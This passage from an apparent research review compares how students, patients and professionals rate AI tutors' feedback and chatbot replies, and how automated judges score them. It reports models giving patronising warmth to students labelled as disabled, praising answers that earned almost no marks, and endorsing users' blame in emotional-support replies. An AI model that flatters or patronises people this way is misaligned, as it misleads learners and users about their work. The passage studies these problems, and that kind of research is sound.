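Both parts of the message seem necessary. In follow-up experiments, neither high standards nor reassurance alone improved motivation among students facing negative stereotypes. Telling someone only that they can "do better" leaves open the possibility that "better" still means mediocre. High standards alone leave students worried that they will fail to meet them and confirm the stereotype.

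Yeager and colleagues then tested this approach, known as *wise feedback*, in schools. Seventh graders (about 12 to 13 years old) received critical comments on an essay from their own teacher, with or without a message about high standards and belief in the student. In one experiment, the message made students more likely to hand in a revision, and in another, it improved their final drafts. The effects were generally larger for Black students, especially those who distrusted school. A third experiment, at a low-income high school, raised Black students' grades by teaching students to interpret criticism as a sign of high standards and belief in their potential.

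The school experiments measured students' behaviour, which makes them more convincing than ratings of imagined feedback. They also extended the earlier results to younger students. But Cohen worked on both sets of experiments, and there doesn't appear to be an independent replication of the school results. The experiments also don't show whether the message would work if it came from a language model. Students may not believe a message of confidence from a program, particularly if everyone gets the same one.

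Treating students as one group of raters can hide the racial differences. A comment that opens with praise could seem kind to students who trust the teacher and patronising to students who suspect prejudice. The students' average score might then match the teachers' even though many students would object to the comment.

### Who receives the warm wording

Language models can change their tone when they learn something about a student. For *Marked Pedagogies*, Mei Tan, Lena Phalen and Dorottya Demszky had four older models comment on 600 essays by eighth-grade students (aged about 13 to 14). The essays stayed the same, but some prompts added a sentence about the student, such as one saying they had a learning disability.

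With that label, the models used "great", "let's", "we", "try" and "easier" more often, and "consider", "reasoning", "analysis" and "argument" less often. One GPT-4o comment began with "Great start to your argument!" and then recommended shorter sentences. Tan calls this "a patronizing warmth" in a summary of the research, *The Linguistic Biases in Personalized Automated Writing Feedback* (2026).

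The 20 words most typical of feedback under the disability label made up about 3.3% of the words when the prompt contained no label, and about 6.6% when it contained that label. The count excluded common words and words about the essay topic. Some increase was inevitable because the researchers had picked those 20 words for being more common with the label, so the size of the increase is more informative than the fact that there was one.

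Students whom the prompt called unmotivated also got more enthusiasm, with words such as "love", "great" and "let's". But when the prompt said that a student fell below academic standards, the models gave short, disapproving corrections. Students who exceeded the standards got praise and suggestions that began with "consider". Names associated with particular racial groups or genders had smaller and less consistent effects than explicit labels.

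Nobody asked students or teachers to rate these comments, and the vocabulary alone can't show that a comment is patronising. "Let's" was also typical of the GPT-4 replies in Handa's study, which both groups rated as more respectful than the originals. The word may become patronising when it goes mainly to students with disabilities, along with simpler advice, rather than to everyone. Students who see only their own feedback can't notice this, and neither can teachers who rate one comment at a time. Raters would need to compare comments on the same essay with and without the label.

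### Praise for weak answers

Models also praise poor work more often than teachers do, even without a label. In *Beyond Score Accuracy*, Zhao, Jiao and Xu (2026) compared comments from instructors and three commercial models on 3,041 answers that 79 students at a Spanish university gave to computer science questions. They estimated tone with software that scores the positive and negative words in a text, from −1 to +1.

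| Comments on answers that instructors graded 0–2 out of 10 | Instructors | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Average tone | −0.07 | +0.17 to +0.26 |
| Contain praise | 22.6% | 47–57% |
| Identify a misunderstanding | 31.5% | 5–7% |
| Suggest an improvement | 3.3% | 60–77% |

For answers graded 8 to 10, the instructors' average tone rose to +0.45. The models' tone averaged 0.37 to 0.40 across all the answers. Zhao and colleagues describe it as uniformly positive, though it was less positive for the weakest answers. It was still positive, on average, for answers that had earned almost no marks.

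A student could take praise for a two-out-of-ten answer as a sign of low expectations. But students who know a program praises everyone might ignore the praise. The models were also far more likely than the instructors to suggest an improvement, which is closer to the strategy feedback students preferred in the experiment by Rattan and colleagues. The instructors more often told students what they had misunderstood. Zhao and colleagues did not ask students which set of comments they would find more respectful, and the answer isn't obvious.

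### Evidence that students and teachers differ

There is little direct evidence that this mechanism makes students and teachers rate AI-written replies differently. No study appears to have varied how condescending a reply is and then compared the two groups' ratings of warmth and respect.

Handa's results give the idea little support. Students' ratings for respect rose by a similar amount to teachers', but they should have risen much less if students had found the supportive wording condescending. Students' ratings of perceived mindset improved less than teachers', but so did their ratings for shame, so students may have reacted less strongly overall. In the conversation about sharing out a remainder, unchallenging praise does not seem to have embarrassed students.

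There is little reason to assume that teachers would miss the implied insult. In Kaspar and Stelz's study, participants who explained the teacher's behaviour only by ability were about 54 years old on average, compared with 38 for those who mentioned only liking. A teacher who rates a model's reply is also an outside reader, and may notice the same low expectations that the student does.

Teachers' beliefs could matter more than their age or job. Those who think mathematical ability is fixed may find it considerate to offer a struggling student easier work. Handa and colleagues asked raters about their beliefs, so anyone with access to the data could check whether these teachers disagree with students more than other teachers do.

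### An invented example

This example uses the child from the opening section who added 3/4 and 1/2 and got 4/6. The reply below and both readings of it are invented.

"Great try! Fractions are hard for lots of people, so please don't worry. I've turned both into quarters for you: 3/4 + 2/4. Let's just add the tops, and then we'll do some easier ones."

| Phrase | What a teacher might see | What a student might see |
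|---|---|---|
| "Great try!" | Credit for effort | Praise for a wrong answer, as if trying was all anyone expected |
| "hard for lots of people, so please don't worry" | Reassurance | "It thinks I'm one of the people who can't do fractions" |
| "I've turned both into quarters for you" | Patient help | "It did the hard part because it thought I couldn't" |
| "Let's just add the tops" | Working together | Talking to me like a little kid |
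| "some easier ones" | A chance to build confidence | "It's given up on me doing the normal ones" |

Only the offer of easier work closely matches anything in Rattan and colleagues' experiment, and they did not test it separately. Many students might like the whole reply, especially if they were already upset about fractions.

A reply modelled on wise feedback might be: "You added the tops and the bottoms, which doesn't work when the pieces are different sizes. You'll need this for harder problems, and I think you can get it. How many quarters are in a half?" It corrects the mistake, sets a standard and leaves the conversion to the child. Some teachers might find it less warm. "I think you can get it" would be more believable if the program could point to something the child had already done well.

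To find out which phrases divide the groups, researchers could remove them from the first reply one at a time and show each version to different students and teachers. Participants could rate warmth, respect and expected embarrassment, and also answer Meyer's question about how able the tutor seems to think the child is. If removing "some easier ones" raised students' ratings for respect much more than teachers', that phrase would be a source of the disagreement. If both groups' ratings rose equally, the phrase would still be worth removing, but it would not explain the disagreement.

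## Other studies that put the same AI text before recipients and professionals

In Handa's study, students and teachers put the four versions of each reply in the same order, but better wording changed students' ratings less than teachers'. We can check whether this pattern repeats in later studies of teaching, medicine, emotional support and safety advice, though none of them measured respect or shame. The medical studies come closest to measuring warmth because they measured *empathy*, which means understanding how another person feels and showing it. A reply can be friendly without being empathetic, so a score for one is only a rough guide to the other.

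Most of the models are old. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude V1 date from 2022 and 2023, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 from 2024 and early 2025. Only two studies used anything newer, GPT-5.0 in one on intensive care and GPT-5.6 in one on emotional support. The results are therefore better evidence of how each group rates text than of how good today's models are.

### Comments on English essays

Coyne, Galvan-Sosa and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?*, gave automatic comments to university students learning English. Each comment highlighted an error in an essay and explained what was wrong and how to fix it. Students could like or dislike each comment. About half of the 1,899 students never opened the feedback screen. The rest viewed 19,470 comments and rated about 3% of them, giving 543 likes and 45 dislikes.

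Four experienced English teachers rated 581 comments for correctness, clarity and overall quality, but not for tone. Students had viewed or rated only 295 of these, so the two groups can be compared only on those. On a five-point scale for overall quality, teachers' ratings averaged 4.12 for comments that students had liked, 4.04 for comments they had viewed without rating, and 3.83 for comments they had disliked. The difference between liked and disliked comments fell just short of statistical significance (p = .0625). Coyne and colleagues conclude that the two groups' ratings capture "fundamentally different constructs".

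That conclusion is too strong for these data. The three averages are in the order we would expect if students and teachers partly agreed. If teachers' scores had a standard deviation of about one point, a comparison with 45 disliked comments would miss a true gap of 0.29 more than half the time. Teachers also agreed only moderately with one another about overall quality (0.45 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Such noise weakens any measured link with another group's ratings, as the correction for unreliability shows.

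The results for each system also suggest some agreement. All three used GPT-4o to correct the student's sentences. One explained the corrections with fixed templates, while the other two had GPT-4o write the explanations, one from the whole sentence at once and the other separately for each correction.

| Source of the explanation | Teachers' average: general sample | Teachers' average: comments students had viewed | Likes as a share of students' ratings |
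|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 3.14 | 3.46 | 90.0% |
| GPT-4o, whole sentence | 4.51 | 4.45 | 95.2% |
| GPT-4o, each correction | 4.36 | 4.57 | 93.1% |

Both groups rated the templates lowest. Teachers rated them at least a point lower than the GPT-4o explanations, and judged that only 28% of those in the general sample explained what was wrong and why. Students disliked 10.0% of the template comments they rated, compared with 5.8% of the GPT-4o comments. Even if every rating came from a different student, chance would produce a gap that large about 6% of the time. Ten students gave a median of 18.5 ratings each, so the evidence for a real difference is weaker still.

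If the students' gap is real, teachers seem to have seen a large improvement and students a small one. But a like button can't record how much a student liked something, and every system got at least 90% likes, so no system could score much higher than another.

When students explained a dislike, they always complained that the comment was wrong or highlighted the wrong words. Teachers checked for the same faults. Students may have cared about other things too, but their written complaints don't suggest that they applied a completely different standard.

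### Feedback on programming exercises

Niousha, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Evaluation Axis*, tested whether teaching quality predicts which feedback students find helpful. Beginning programming students at the University of California, Berkeley, received a message from a GPT-4 tutor whenever their code failed a test. The researchers analysed 10,235 submissions from autumn 2024 and autumn 2025, and students had rated the feedback on about 38% of them.

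GPT-4.1, rather than a teacher, labelled the full set of messages. It used eight criteria from a published teaching rubric, such as whether a message identified the mistake, offered guidance or gave away the answer. Two people checked 20 interactions, and their agreement with GPT-4.1 was only moderate, at 0.65 and 0.44. The study therefore compares students' opinions with GPT-4.1's application of the rubric, and teachers might have judged the messages differently.

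The researchers estimated that offering guidance raised the odds of a student calling a message helpful by about 42%, holding the other criteria constant. For example, if students found 60 out of 100 messages without guidance helpful, they would find about 68 out of 100 helpful if the messages offered guidance but were otherwise similar.

Identifying the mistake lowered the odds by about 41%. Niousha and colleagues infer that students find feedback less helpful when it only points out what is wrong. This result is fragile because it became statistically significant only when the researchers also accounted for how students had used the feedback. It also depends on a small number of exceptions, since the tutors identified the mistake in 94% to 98% of messages. Students showed no clear preference for or against messages that gave away the answer, although a teacher might expect them to prefer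 those messages.

The researchers also measured whether students' next edits followed the feedback and whether those edits were correct. They argue that this behaviour is more closely related to helpfulness than teaching quality is. However, neither behaviour nor teaching quality explains much about why students found one message more helpful than another. Each improved on a model with no predictors by less than 1% (a pseudo-R² of 0.0047 for behaviour and 0.0048 for teaching quality), and combining them raised the pseudo-R² only to 0.0064. The top rating, "helpful, all fixed", also partly recorded whether the student's edit had worked.

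Tone is one possible reason, but this study couldn't test it. GPT-4.1 labelled every message either encouraging or neutral, and the analysis treated both as equally good.

The study did compare two versions of the tutor. The 2025 version, which looked for common misconceptions before writing its feedback, scored higher than the 2024 version on most of the rubric. Students were also more likely to find its messages helpful, although different students used each version.

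### Replies to cancer patients

In a 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, Chen and colleagues had 45 cancer patients and three physicians rate the empathy of replies to questions about cancer. Physicians wrote some of the replies, and Claude V1, an early Anthropic model, wrote the others.

Patients gave the physicians' replies an average of 2.01 for empathy and Claude's replies 3.35. The three physicians who rated the replies gave them 2.24 and 3.51. Both groups found Claude more empathetic, by 1.34 points among patients and 1.27 among physicians. Unlike the students in Handa's study, the patients saw at least as much improvement as the professionals. Patients scored both kinds of reply about 0.2 points lower than the physicians did, but that gap could easily come from the choice of physicians, since one generous rater can shift the average of a panel of three.

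Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages*, got a very different result. They collected 4,257 written consultations between cancer patients and 17 oncologists in China, then had GPT-4 answer the same messages. Three oncologists and 20 people in treatment for cancer rated the empathy of both sets of replies from 1 to 5, without labels showing who wrote them. The averages below come from the counts in the paper, with gaps calculated before rounding.

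| What the patient wanted | Raters | Physicians' replies | GPT-4's replies | Gap (GPT-4 − physicians) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An explanation of symptoms or results | Oncologists | 2.48 | 4.01 | +1.53 |
| | Patients | 3.70 | 3.64 | −0.06 |
| A decision about treatment | Oncologists | 3.13 | 3.43 | +0.31 |
| | Patients | 3.94 | 2.56 | −1.37 |

Bai and colleagues conclude that patients consistently found the physicians more empathetic than GPT-4. For explanations, however, the patients' gap was only 0.06 points, which was statistically significant (p = .04) because the study had 2,364 messages of this kind. Patients technically reversed the oncologists' ranking, but the difference in the size of the gap is more important. Oncologists found GPT-4's explanations much more empathetic than the physicians', while patients found them about equally empathetic.

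For treatment decisions, there was a clear difference in ranking. Oncologists found GPT-4 slightly more empathetic, while patients strongly favoured the physicians.

Patients also rated only 51% of GPT-4's replies about treatment as at least moderately trustworthy, compared with 93% of the physicians'. The oncologists judged 97% of GPT-4's replies and 98% of the physicians' to be fully accurate, so factual errors can't explain most of this gap. Missing background information is a more plausible reason. Some of the physicians already knew the patient, while GPT-4 had only the patient's messages. In one case, a patient with a history of breast cancer complained of lasting back pain, and GPT-4 attributed it to the muscles or bones. A physician would have considered whether the cancer had spread. A patient could easily feel that such a reply showed no understanding of their situation, even if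 it included kind words.

Bai and colleagues suggest that length mattered too. GPT-4 added comforting words, lifestyle advice and reminders about check-ups, which the oncologists may have read as caring. Patients may have struggled to find the important information among the extras. The study didn't test either explanation, for example by giving GPT-4 the patient's history or shortening its replies.

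There are also reasons to doubt how carefully people rated the replies. Each patient was assigned a tenth of the consultations, about 850 replies, and was not paid. Two of the oncologists had to rate all 8,514 replies for completeness, accuracy, safety and empathy during the two-month study, or about 140 replies every day. Tired raters might give high scores to anything long and orderly. Tiredness is less likely to explain the patients' ratings, which favoured the physicians strongly for one type of message and hardly at all for the other.

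### A bowel disease study with contradictory figures

*Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared specialists' and GPT-3.5's replies to 263 questions from a Chinese guidebook on inflammatory bowel disease. Three doctors and three patients rated every reply on a five-point scale. According to the paper, patients found the specialists' replies more empathetic (p = .003), while doctors found no significant difference (p = .70).

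Across all six raters, GPT-3.5 averaged 4.06 for empathy and the specialists averaged 3.99, yet the paper's text describes GPT-3.5 as inferior. Three doctors and three patients each rated everything, so the overall gap of 0.07 should be the average of the two groups' gaps. If the doctors' gap was close to zero, the patients must have favoured GPT-3.5 by about 0.14.

The paper either swaps the two overall averages or reverses the patients' preference. The proportion of high empathy scores, 75% for GPT-3.5 and 72% for the specialists, fits the averages as printed. The text doesn't give separate averages for patients, so readers can't tell which error it is. On either reading, patients saw a small gap and doctors saw almost none, so the two groups differed more in the size of the gap than in the ranking.

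The two groups did disagree about accuracy. Doctors rated the specialists' replies as more accurate (p = .02), while patients rated GPT-3.5's higher (p < .001). Doctors are better able to judge medical accuracy, so their ratings deserve more weight here. But the three doctors had also co-written the paper, and two of the six raters said near the end that they could tell the two styles apart. The doctors might have recognised and favoured the replies of fellow specialists.

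On the 20 questions where patients had helped write the guidebook's answers, the guidebook did better than GPT-3.5 (p = .006). This may mean that patients are good at writing for other patients, but their contributions mostly covered psychological problems, so GPT-3.5 may have been weaker on that subject.

### Agreement in other medical studies

Other research suggests that the reversal Bai's team found is unusual. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (2025) reviewed 15 studies and found that AI scored higher for empathy in 13 of them. The average advantage in the 13 studies with usable data was 0.87 standard deviations. The review warns that the studies used proxy raters instead of the patients who had asked the questions.

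Both clinicians and patients have rated AI's answers as more empathetic than physicians'. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (2026) describes a study by Ayers and colleagues in which clinicians rated 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers as empathetic, compared with 4.6% of physicians' answers. In *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?* (2024), patients gave ChatGPT an average empathy rating of 4.18 and physicians 2.70. The two studies used different questions and replies, so the sizes of their gaps can't be compared.

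*Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* (Kokita, Haruna and colleagues, 2026) offers a better comparison, with a newer model. The study used 15 questions that patients or relatives might ask about life-threatening illness in intensive care. Doctors wrote one answer to each question, GPT-5.0 wrote another, and different doctors revised GPT-5.0 drafts to produce a third. Thirty doctors and nurses and 15 people from outside healthcare rated all 45 answers for empathy, using the same five-point scale and written guidance.

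Both groups rated the revised drafts highest, and neither rated the doctors' own answers significantly differently from GPT-5.0's. The doctors and nurses ranked the three versions more consistently, scoring 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.33 for the outsiders. But the outsiders' score has a 95% range of 0.08 to 0.76, so the groups may have been equally consistent. A single rater's reliability was about 0.28 in both groups, so averages over 15 or 30 raters would be reliable enough to compare the groups answer by answer. The 15 outsiders were only imagining that they or a relative were seriously ill, and a grieving family might react differently.

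Kim, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages* that ratings from the public and clinicians don't always match. Thirty members of the public rated their satisfaction with replies to patients' messages, and six clinicians rated the replies' information quality and empathy. The public was most satisfied with AI replies about heart problems, while the clinicians gave their highest ratings to AI replies about hormone disorders.

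That contrast depends on a very small difference. Satisfaction averaged 4.09 for heart problems and 4.00 for hormone disorders, and the standard error of the gap was about 0.24, so the order could easily have been reversed. The public's preference for AI replies over clinicians' replies was much clearer, at 3.96 against 3.05, but length may have contributed. The AI replies averaged 1,471 characters and the clinicians' 254, and among the clinicians' replies, longer ones satisfied people more.

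In *AI-simulated clinical consultations* (2026), three patients and three clinicians rated a chatbot acting as a doctor in four consultations. Each group judged it empathetic in 10 of its 12 ratings. Patients rated its communication slightly higher than clinicians did and thought it better organised. Because the study included only one chatbot, it could find differences between the groups in level but not in effect or ranking.

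### Emotional support

People who ask a chatbot for comfort may want agreement that a professional would avoid giving. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) examined this in *What Users Cannot See*, using about 3,000 Reddit posts in which people described their problems. GPT-5.6 answered each post three times: once without special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist.

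The researchers looked for three behaviours in the replies. *Soothing* means comforting the writer and affirming their worth, which is close to warmth. *Reframing* means offering another way to see the situation. *Endorsing* means agreeing with the writer about what caused the problem or who is to blame, or intensifying the emotions.

Two clinically trained annotators from a university counselling programme marked these behaviours in 60 replies. About three American adults recruited through Prolific, whom the study calls lay raters, rated each reply. The first two columns of figures below measure agreement, and the last two compare the lay raters' majority view with the cases on which both experts agreed.

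| Behaviour | Agreement between the two experts | Agreement between expert and lay averages | Present according to experts: lay raters saw it | Absent according to experts: lay raters saw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 0.80 | 0.53 | 86% | 41% |
| Reframing | 0.69 | 0.51 | 67% | 20% |
| Endorsing | 0.40 | 0.41 | 60% | 14% |

Lay raters missed 12 of the 30 instances of endorsing that both experts had marked. Chi and colleagues call this a blind spot and argue that favourable ratings from users can hide replies that reinforce a harmful view of events. But endorsing was hard for the experts to judge too, with agreement of 0.40 (95% range 0.04 to 0.64). The lay raters' detection rate is also uncertain (range 42% to 75%), so they may have been no worse at noticing endorsing than reframing.

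Lay raters found the three versions about equally helpful, with averages from 2.73 to 2.87 out of 4. In the full set of replies, the friend version contained more endorsement and less reframing than the therapist version. A counsellor might therefore have a clear preference where members of the public have none, which would be a difference in effect. The experts in this study didn't rate helpfulness, so we don't know whether they would have preferred the therapist version.

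The lay raters were also reading about someone else's problems. The person who wrote the post might find it even harder to notice that a comforting reply is just agreeing with them, or might be more sensitive to being contradicted.

A similar problem could arise in tutoring. Suppose a student writes, "I only failed because the teacher hates me," and the tutor replies, "That sounds so unfair." The student may hear kindness and respect, while a teacher may worry that the reply accepts an explanation that could be wrong. If raters were asked only about warmth, they would favour the reply, and their ratings would not show the teacher's concern.

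### Safety advice for people facing abuse

*Technology-facilitated abuse* is the use of phones, online accounts, trackers and other technology to harass, watch or control someone. For *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026) gathered questions from published research, Reddit and Quora about such abuse by partners. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 answered the questions, as did Ruth and Aimee, two chatbots for people abused by their partners.

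Researchers with experience in the field checked the replies for accuracy, completeness and safety, and found at least one fault in 86% of them. A separate group of 114 people who had experienced this kind of abuse read replies to other people's questions and rated how confident they would be in following the advice and how difficult that would be. They were more positive than the researchers and felt at least somewhat confident about most of the advice.

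Prakash and colleagues then tested whether survivors gave better ratings to the replies that experts had found perfect. They found no significant difference, but only 22 replies qualified as perfect. The analysis also split the perfect and imperfect replies among four chatbots, making eight groups and 28 pairs to compare. One chatbot, Aimee, had only two perfect replies, each with three or four survivor ratings. A test this weak could miss a large difference, and the researchers suggest the small sample as a possible explanation.

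The overall results for each chatbot are more informative. Ruth did badly with both groups. The experts found inaccuracies in 62% of its replies, the highest rate of the four, and survivors had the least confidence in its advice.

The groups' ratings diverged more for Aimee. Survivors gave it the highest average for confidence, 2.35 on a scale from 0 to 3, and the lowest for difficulty, but the experts judged 74% of its replies unsafe, also the highest of the four. Survivors didn't rate Aimee reliably higher than Claude or GPT-4o, but their ratings didn't reflect the safety problem.

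These results don't necessarily mean the groups disagreed. A reply can be easy to follow because it leaves out a warning that would make people hesitate. The most common safety faults were not telling survivors to avoid alerting the abuser and not warning them that changes such as securing an account could make the abuse worse. Survivors mentioned the danger of making the abuse worse 72 times in their comments. One worried that getting a separate phone plan would start an argument with the spouse who paid the bills.

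Survivors also raised problems that the experts hadn't scored. They described replies as overwhelming 71 times, and 41 of those comments were about Ruth, which began every reply with a standard introduction. Sixty-eight survivors mentioned emotional difficulties such as fear or panic, and the researchers concluded that survivors preferred encouraging replies to detached ones. The experts marked replies down for leaving things out, but adding every missing detail would make some replies harder for a frightened person to use.

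### What each group judged

The studies vary a good deal in whether they asked recipients and professionals the same question. The table includes lay raters standing in for recipients.

| Study | Model | Recipients or lay raters judged | Professionals judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coyne and colleagues | GPT-4o | Like or dislike | Correctness, clarity, quality | Possible difference in effect |
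| Niousha and colleagues | GPT-4 | Helpfulness | Nothing; GPT-4.1 applied a teaching rubric | Same tutor favoured |
| Chen and colleagues | Claude V1 | Empathy | Empathy | Difference in level |
| Bai and colleagues | GPT-4 | Empathy, completeness, trust | Empathy, completeness, accuracy, safety | Difference in ranking for treatment decisions |
| Yan and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Empathy, completeness, accuracy, quality | The same four qualities | Unclear for empathy; difference in ranking for accuracy |
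| Kokita and colleagues | GPT-5.0 | Empathy | Empathy, medical validity | Same version favoured |
| Kim and colleagues | GPT-4 and a Stanford system | Satisfaction | Information quality, empathy | Too uncertain to classify |
| Chi and colleagues | GPT-5.6 | Nine behaviours, helpfulness, desirability | Nine behaviours | Lay raters missed some endorsing |
| Prakash and colleagues | GPT-4o, Claude 3.7, Ruth, Aimee | Confidence, difficulty | Accuracy, completeness, safety | No detectable link |

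The studies that asked both groups about empathy don't consistently repeat Handa's pattern. Patients saw slightly more improvement than physicians in Chen's study, but much less than oncologists in Bai's. The type of message seems to matter as much as the type of rater, since the same patients in Bai's study were almost neutral about GPT-4's explanations but strongly disliked its treatment advice. Students might similarly accept an AI tutor's explanations but object when it judges their work or tells them what to study next, and averaging the ratings of all its replies would hide that difference.

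A weak relationship between the groups' ratings is hard to interpret when the groups answered different questions. Survivors who find a reply easy to follow and experts who find it unsafe can both be right. Prakash's team could have tested for disagreement more directly by also asking survivors whether the advice would be safe in their own homes, and asking the experts how hard survivors would find it to follow.

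## Whose ratings automated judges reproduce

The study of programming feedback used GPT-4.1 in place of teachers. Many developers go further and replace all human raters with an automated judge when they compare models. Which model wins can then depend on whether the judge's scores match students' ratings, teachers' ratings or neither.

### Setting up and checking a judge

A developer sets up a judge by writing a prompt. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical prompt to have a model score news summaries. The prompt defines one quality, such as coherence, and explains what each score from 1 to 5 means. It then lists the steps to follow and ends with the article, the summary and a blank for the score. The researchers averaged the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the model gave it, and rounded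 the result. For example, a 60% chance of a 3 and a 40% chance of a 4 average to 3.4, so the summary gets a 3.

Some prompts also include examples that people have already scored. Others ask for pairwise comparisons, but judges tend to favour whichever text comes first, according to *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026). In *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (2025), Pal Chowdhury, Zhang and colleagues therefore ran every comparison in both orders and recorded a tie if the answer changed, which happened in about 17% of comparisons.

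Developers check a judge by comparing its scores with people's scores for the same texts, and the result depends partly on which statistic they use. In the news study, experts gave 86% of the summaries a 5 for fluency, while a judge built on the model Gemma 3 gave much lower scores and matched the experts' only 13% of the time. Its agreement with them was −0.38, which is worse than chance. But its unrounded scores tended to be higher for the summaries that the experts rated higher (a rank correlation of 0.25). A judge that gave every summary a 5 would match the experts 86% of the time, but its scores couldn't be used to choose between summaries.

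### How a judge can pass and still miss students' views

Suppose teachers and students rate four replies for respect, and the judge's scores happen to equal the teachers'. All the numbers are invented.

| Reply | Teachers | Students | Average of the two groups | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 5 | 4.0 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 2 | 3.0 | 4 |
| D | 5 | 4 | 4.5 | 5 |

The judge's scores have a correlation of 1 with the teachers' ratings and 0 with the students'. The judge ranks C above B, although students rated B three points higher. A developer who checks it against the average of the two groups gets a correlation of 0.71, which looks respectable despite the zero correlation with students. If teachers supply three quarters of the ratings in the average, the figure rises to 0.95.

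Training the judge to match the average doesn't solve the problem, because a judge that reproduced the fourth column exactly would correlate at only 0.71 with each group. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) makes the same point about subjective tasks in general.

Students and teachers probably agree more than this in practice, but that makes the problem harder to notice. If their underlying views correlated at 0.64, as in the earlier worked example, a judge that copied the teachers would correlate at 0.91 with the average of the two groups but only 0.64 with the students.

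### Models and educators rating the same tutors

Pal Chowdhury's team compared human tutors with MWPTutor, a mathematics tutor built on GPT-4, using the first five turns of conversations about 210 word problems. An AI played the student in every conversation. Thirty-five people who reported teaching experience judged the conversations in pairs, with five people judging each pair, and did not know that AI was involved. GPT-4o, Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 405B judged the same pairs using the same definitions. The shares below come from the counts in the paper, and the remaining judgments were ties.

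| Quality | Educators: AI tutor better | Educators: human better | Models: AI tutor better | Models: human better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conciseness | 52% | 40% | 62% | 23% |
| Engagement | 48% | 43% | 64% | 15% |
| Empathy | 51% | 38% | 74% | 10% |
| Scaffolding (helping without giving the answer) | 51% | 40% | 74% | 7% |

The models and the educators favoured the same tutor on all four qualities, but the models favoured it far more heavily. According to the paper's abstract, 80% of annotators preferred the AI tutor more often for empathy. An annotator who favoured it in 16 of 30 pairs counts the same in that figure as one who favoured it in all 30, so the figure makes the educators look closer to the models than they were.

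Pal Chowdhury and colleagues suspect that the models are biased towards machine-written text. Noise may also contribute, because the educators agreed only slightly with one another and inconsistent choices pull the totals towards an even split. But the educators' scores for individual pairs were also only weakly related to the models' scores, and noise probably explains only part of that.

The definition of empathy may also have helped the models, because it listed signs that a model can find easily, such as "Good Job" and "we" instead of "you".

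GPT-4o also compared the tutors on "Respect Students", a quality from a survey of trainee teachers. It favoured the AI tutor in 160 pairs and the human in 10, with 40 ties. Nobody checked these verdicts against human ones, and the researchers noticed that GPT-4o often replaced the supplied definitions with its own reading of a quality's name. No real students took part, so the study can't show whose verdicts were closer to students' own.

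### Experts and crowd workers

The news summaries came with ratings from three experts and five crowd workers, so Haldar and colleagues could compare the same judges with both groups. On coherence, Gemma 3's agreement was 0.52 with the experts and about −0.11 with the crowd workers, while Qwen 3.5's was 0.56 and −0.13. Both judges also agreed more with the experts on relevance and factual consistency. Fluency was the exception, as both judges' agreement with the experts was negative.

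Carelessness alone doesn't explain the crowd workers' ratings, because they agreed with one another slightly more than the experts did at first (0.49 against 0.41). The experts reached 0.71 only after a second round to correct their ratings. The crowd workers seem to have shared a different view from the experts, giving each summary similar scores for all four qualities. Crowd workers reading news summaries are a poor substitute for students receiving feedback, but whether these automated judges passed a check would have depended on which group's ratings were used.

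### Fair comparisons between judges and people

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the common claim that automated judges agree with people better than people agree with one another. For judges of computer code and of the notes programmers write to explain code changes, it finds that much of this advantage depends on how the comparison is made.

Six people rated how well each note explained the reason for a change. On the notes they disagreed about most, GPT-4's agreement with their median score was 0.63, while the raters' agreement with one another was 0.40. But a median of six scores is steadier than one person's score, so it is easier to match. When the researchers compared each person with the median of the other five, agreement was 0.57, no longer significantly different from GPT-4's.

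For summaries of code, GPT-4-turbo's lead on disputed items remained after this correction. The researchers then replaced the model with a human rater and found a lead of similar size. They had selected those summaries because the other raters disagreed, which made any rater outside that group look good by comparison.

Over all items, the best judges from the original studies scored below the human comparison on every task, although the difference for code readability could be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 were not consistently better than those older judges. One system that combined several AI agents did at least as well as a person on readability. He et al. recommend keeping human review for disputed items, which in tutoring would include replies on which students and teachers disagree.

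### Softened corrections and self-answered questions

In *EduFair-Bench*, Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues (2026) used an automated judge to test whether AI tutors treat students differently according to their background. An AI played all the students. Three researchers in AI and education labelled 180 tutor turns, and the judge's agreement with them ranged from 0.79 to 1.00 (for tone).

The tone score was supposed to reward corrections that neither discourage students nor falsely validate their answers. But the scoring guide gave credit for any softening, such as praise before a correction. In one conversation, the student wrongly suggested steam and the tutor began, "Exactly! You're on the right track." The judge and the researchers all gave this full marks for tone. Perfect agreement here means that the judge can recognise softened wording, not that students would find it respectful or even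 notice that they had been corrected.

Later in the conversation, the tutor asked why scientists call a fluid "supercritical" and then gave the reason in the same turn. The judge gave credit for guiding the student and leaving them something to do, while the researchers gave none. The paper documents this mistake in only one conversation, so we don't know how common it is. Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues argue that it would not distort their results because it affects all groups of students equally. That argument does not hold when a developer compares two tutors and one answers its own questions more often.

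### Telling a judge to answer as a student

Telling the judge to answer as a student is an obvious remedy, but no study appears to have tested whether this brings its scores for respect or shame closer to real students' scores.

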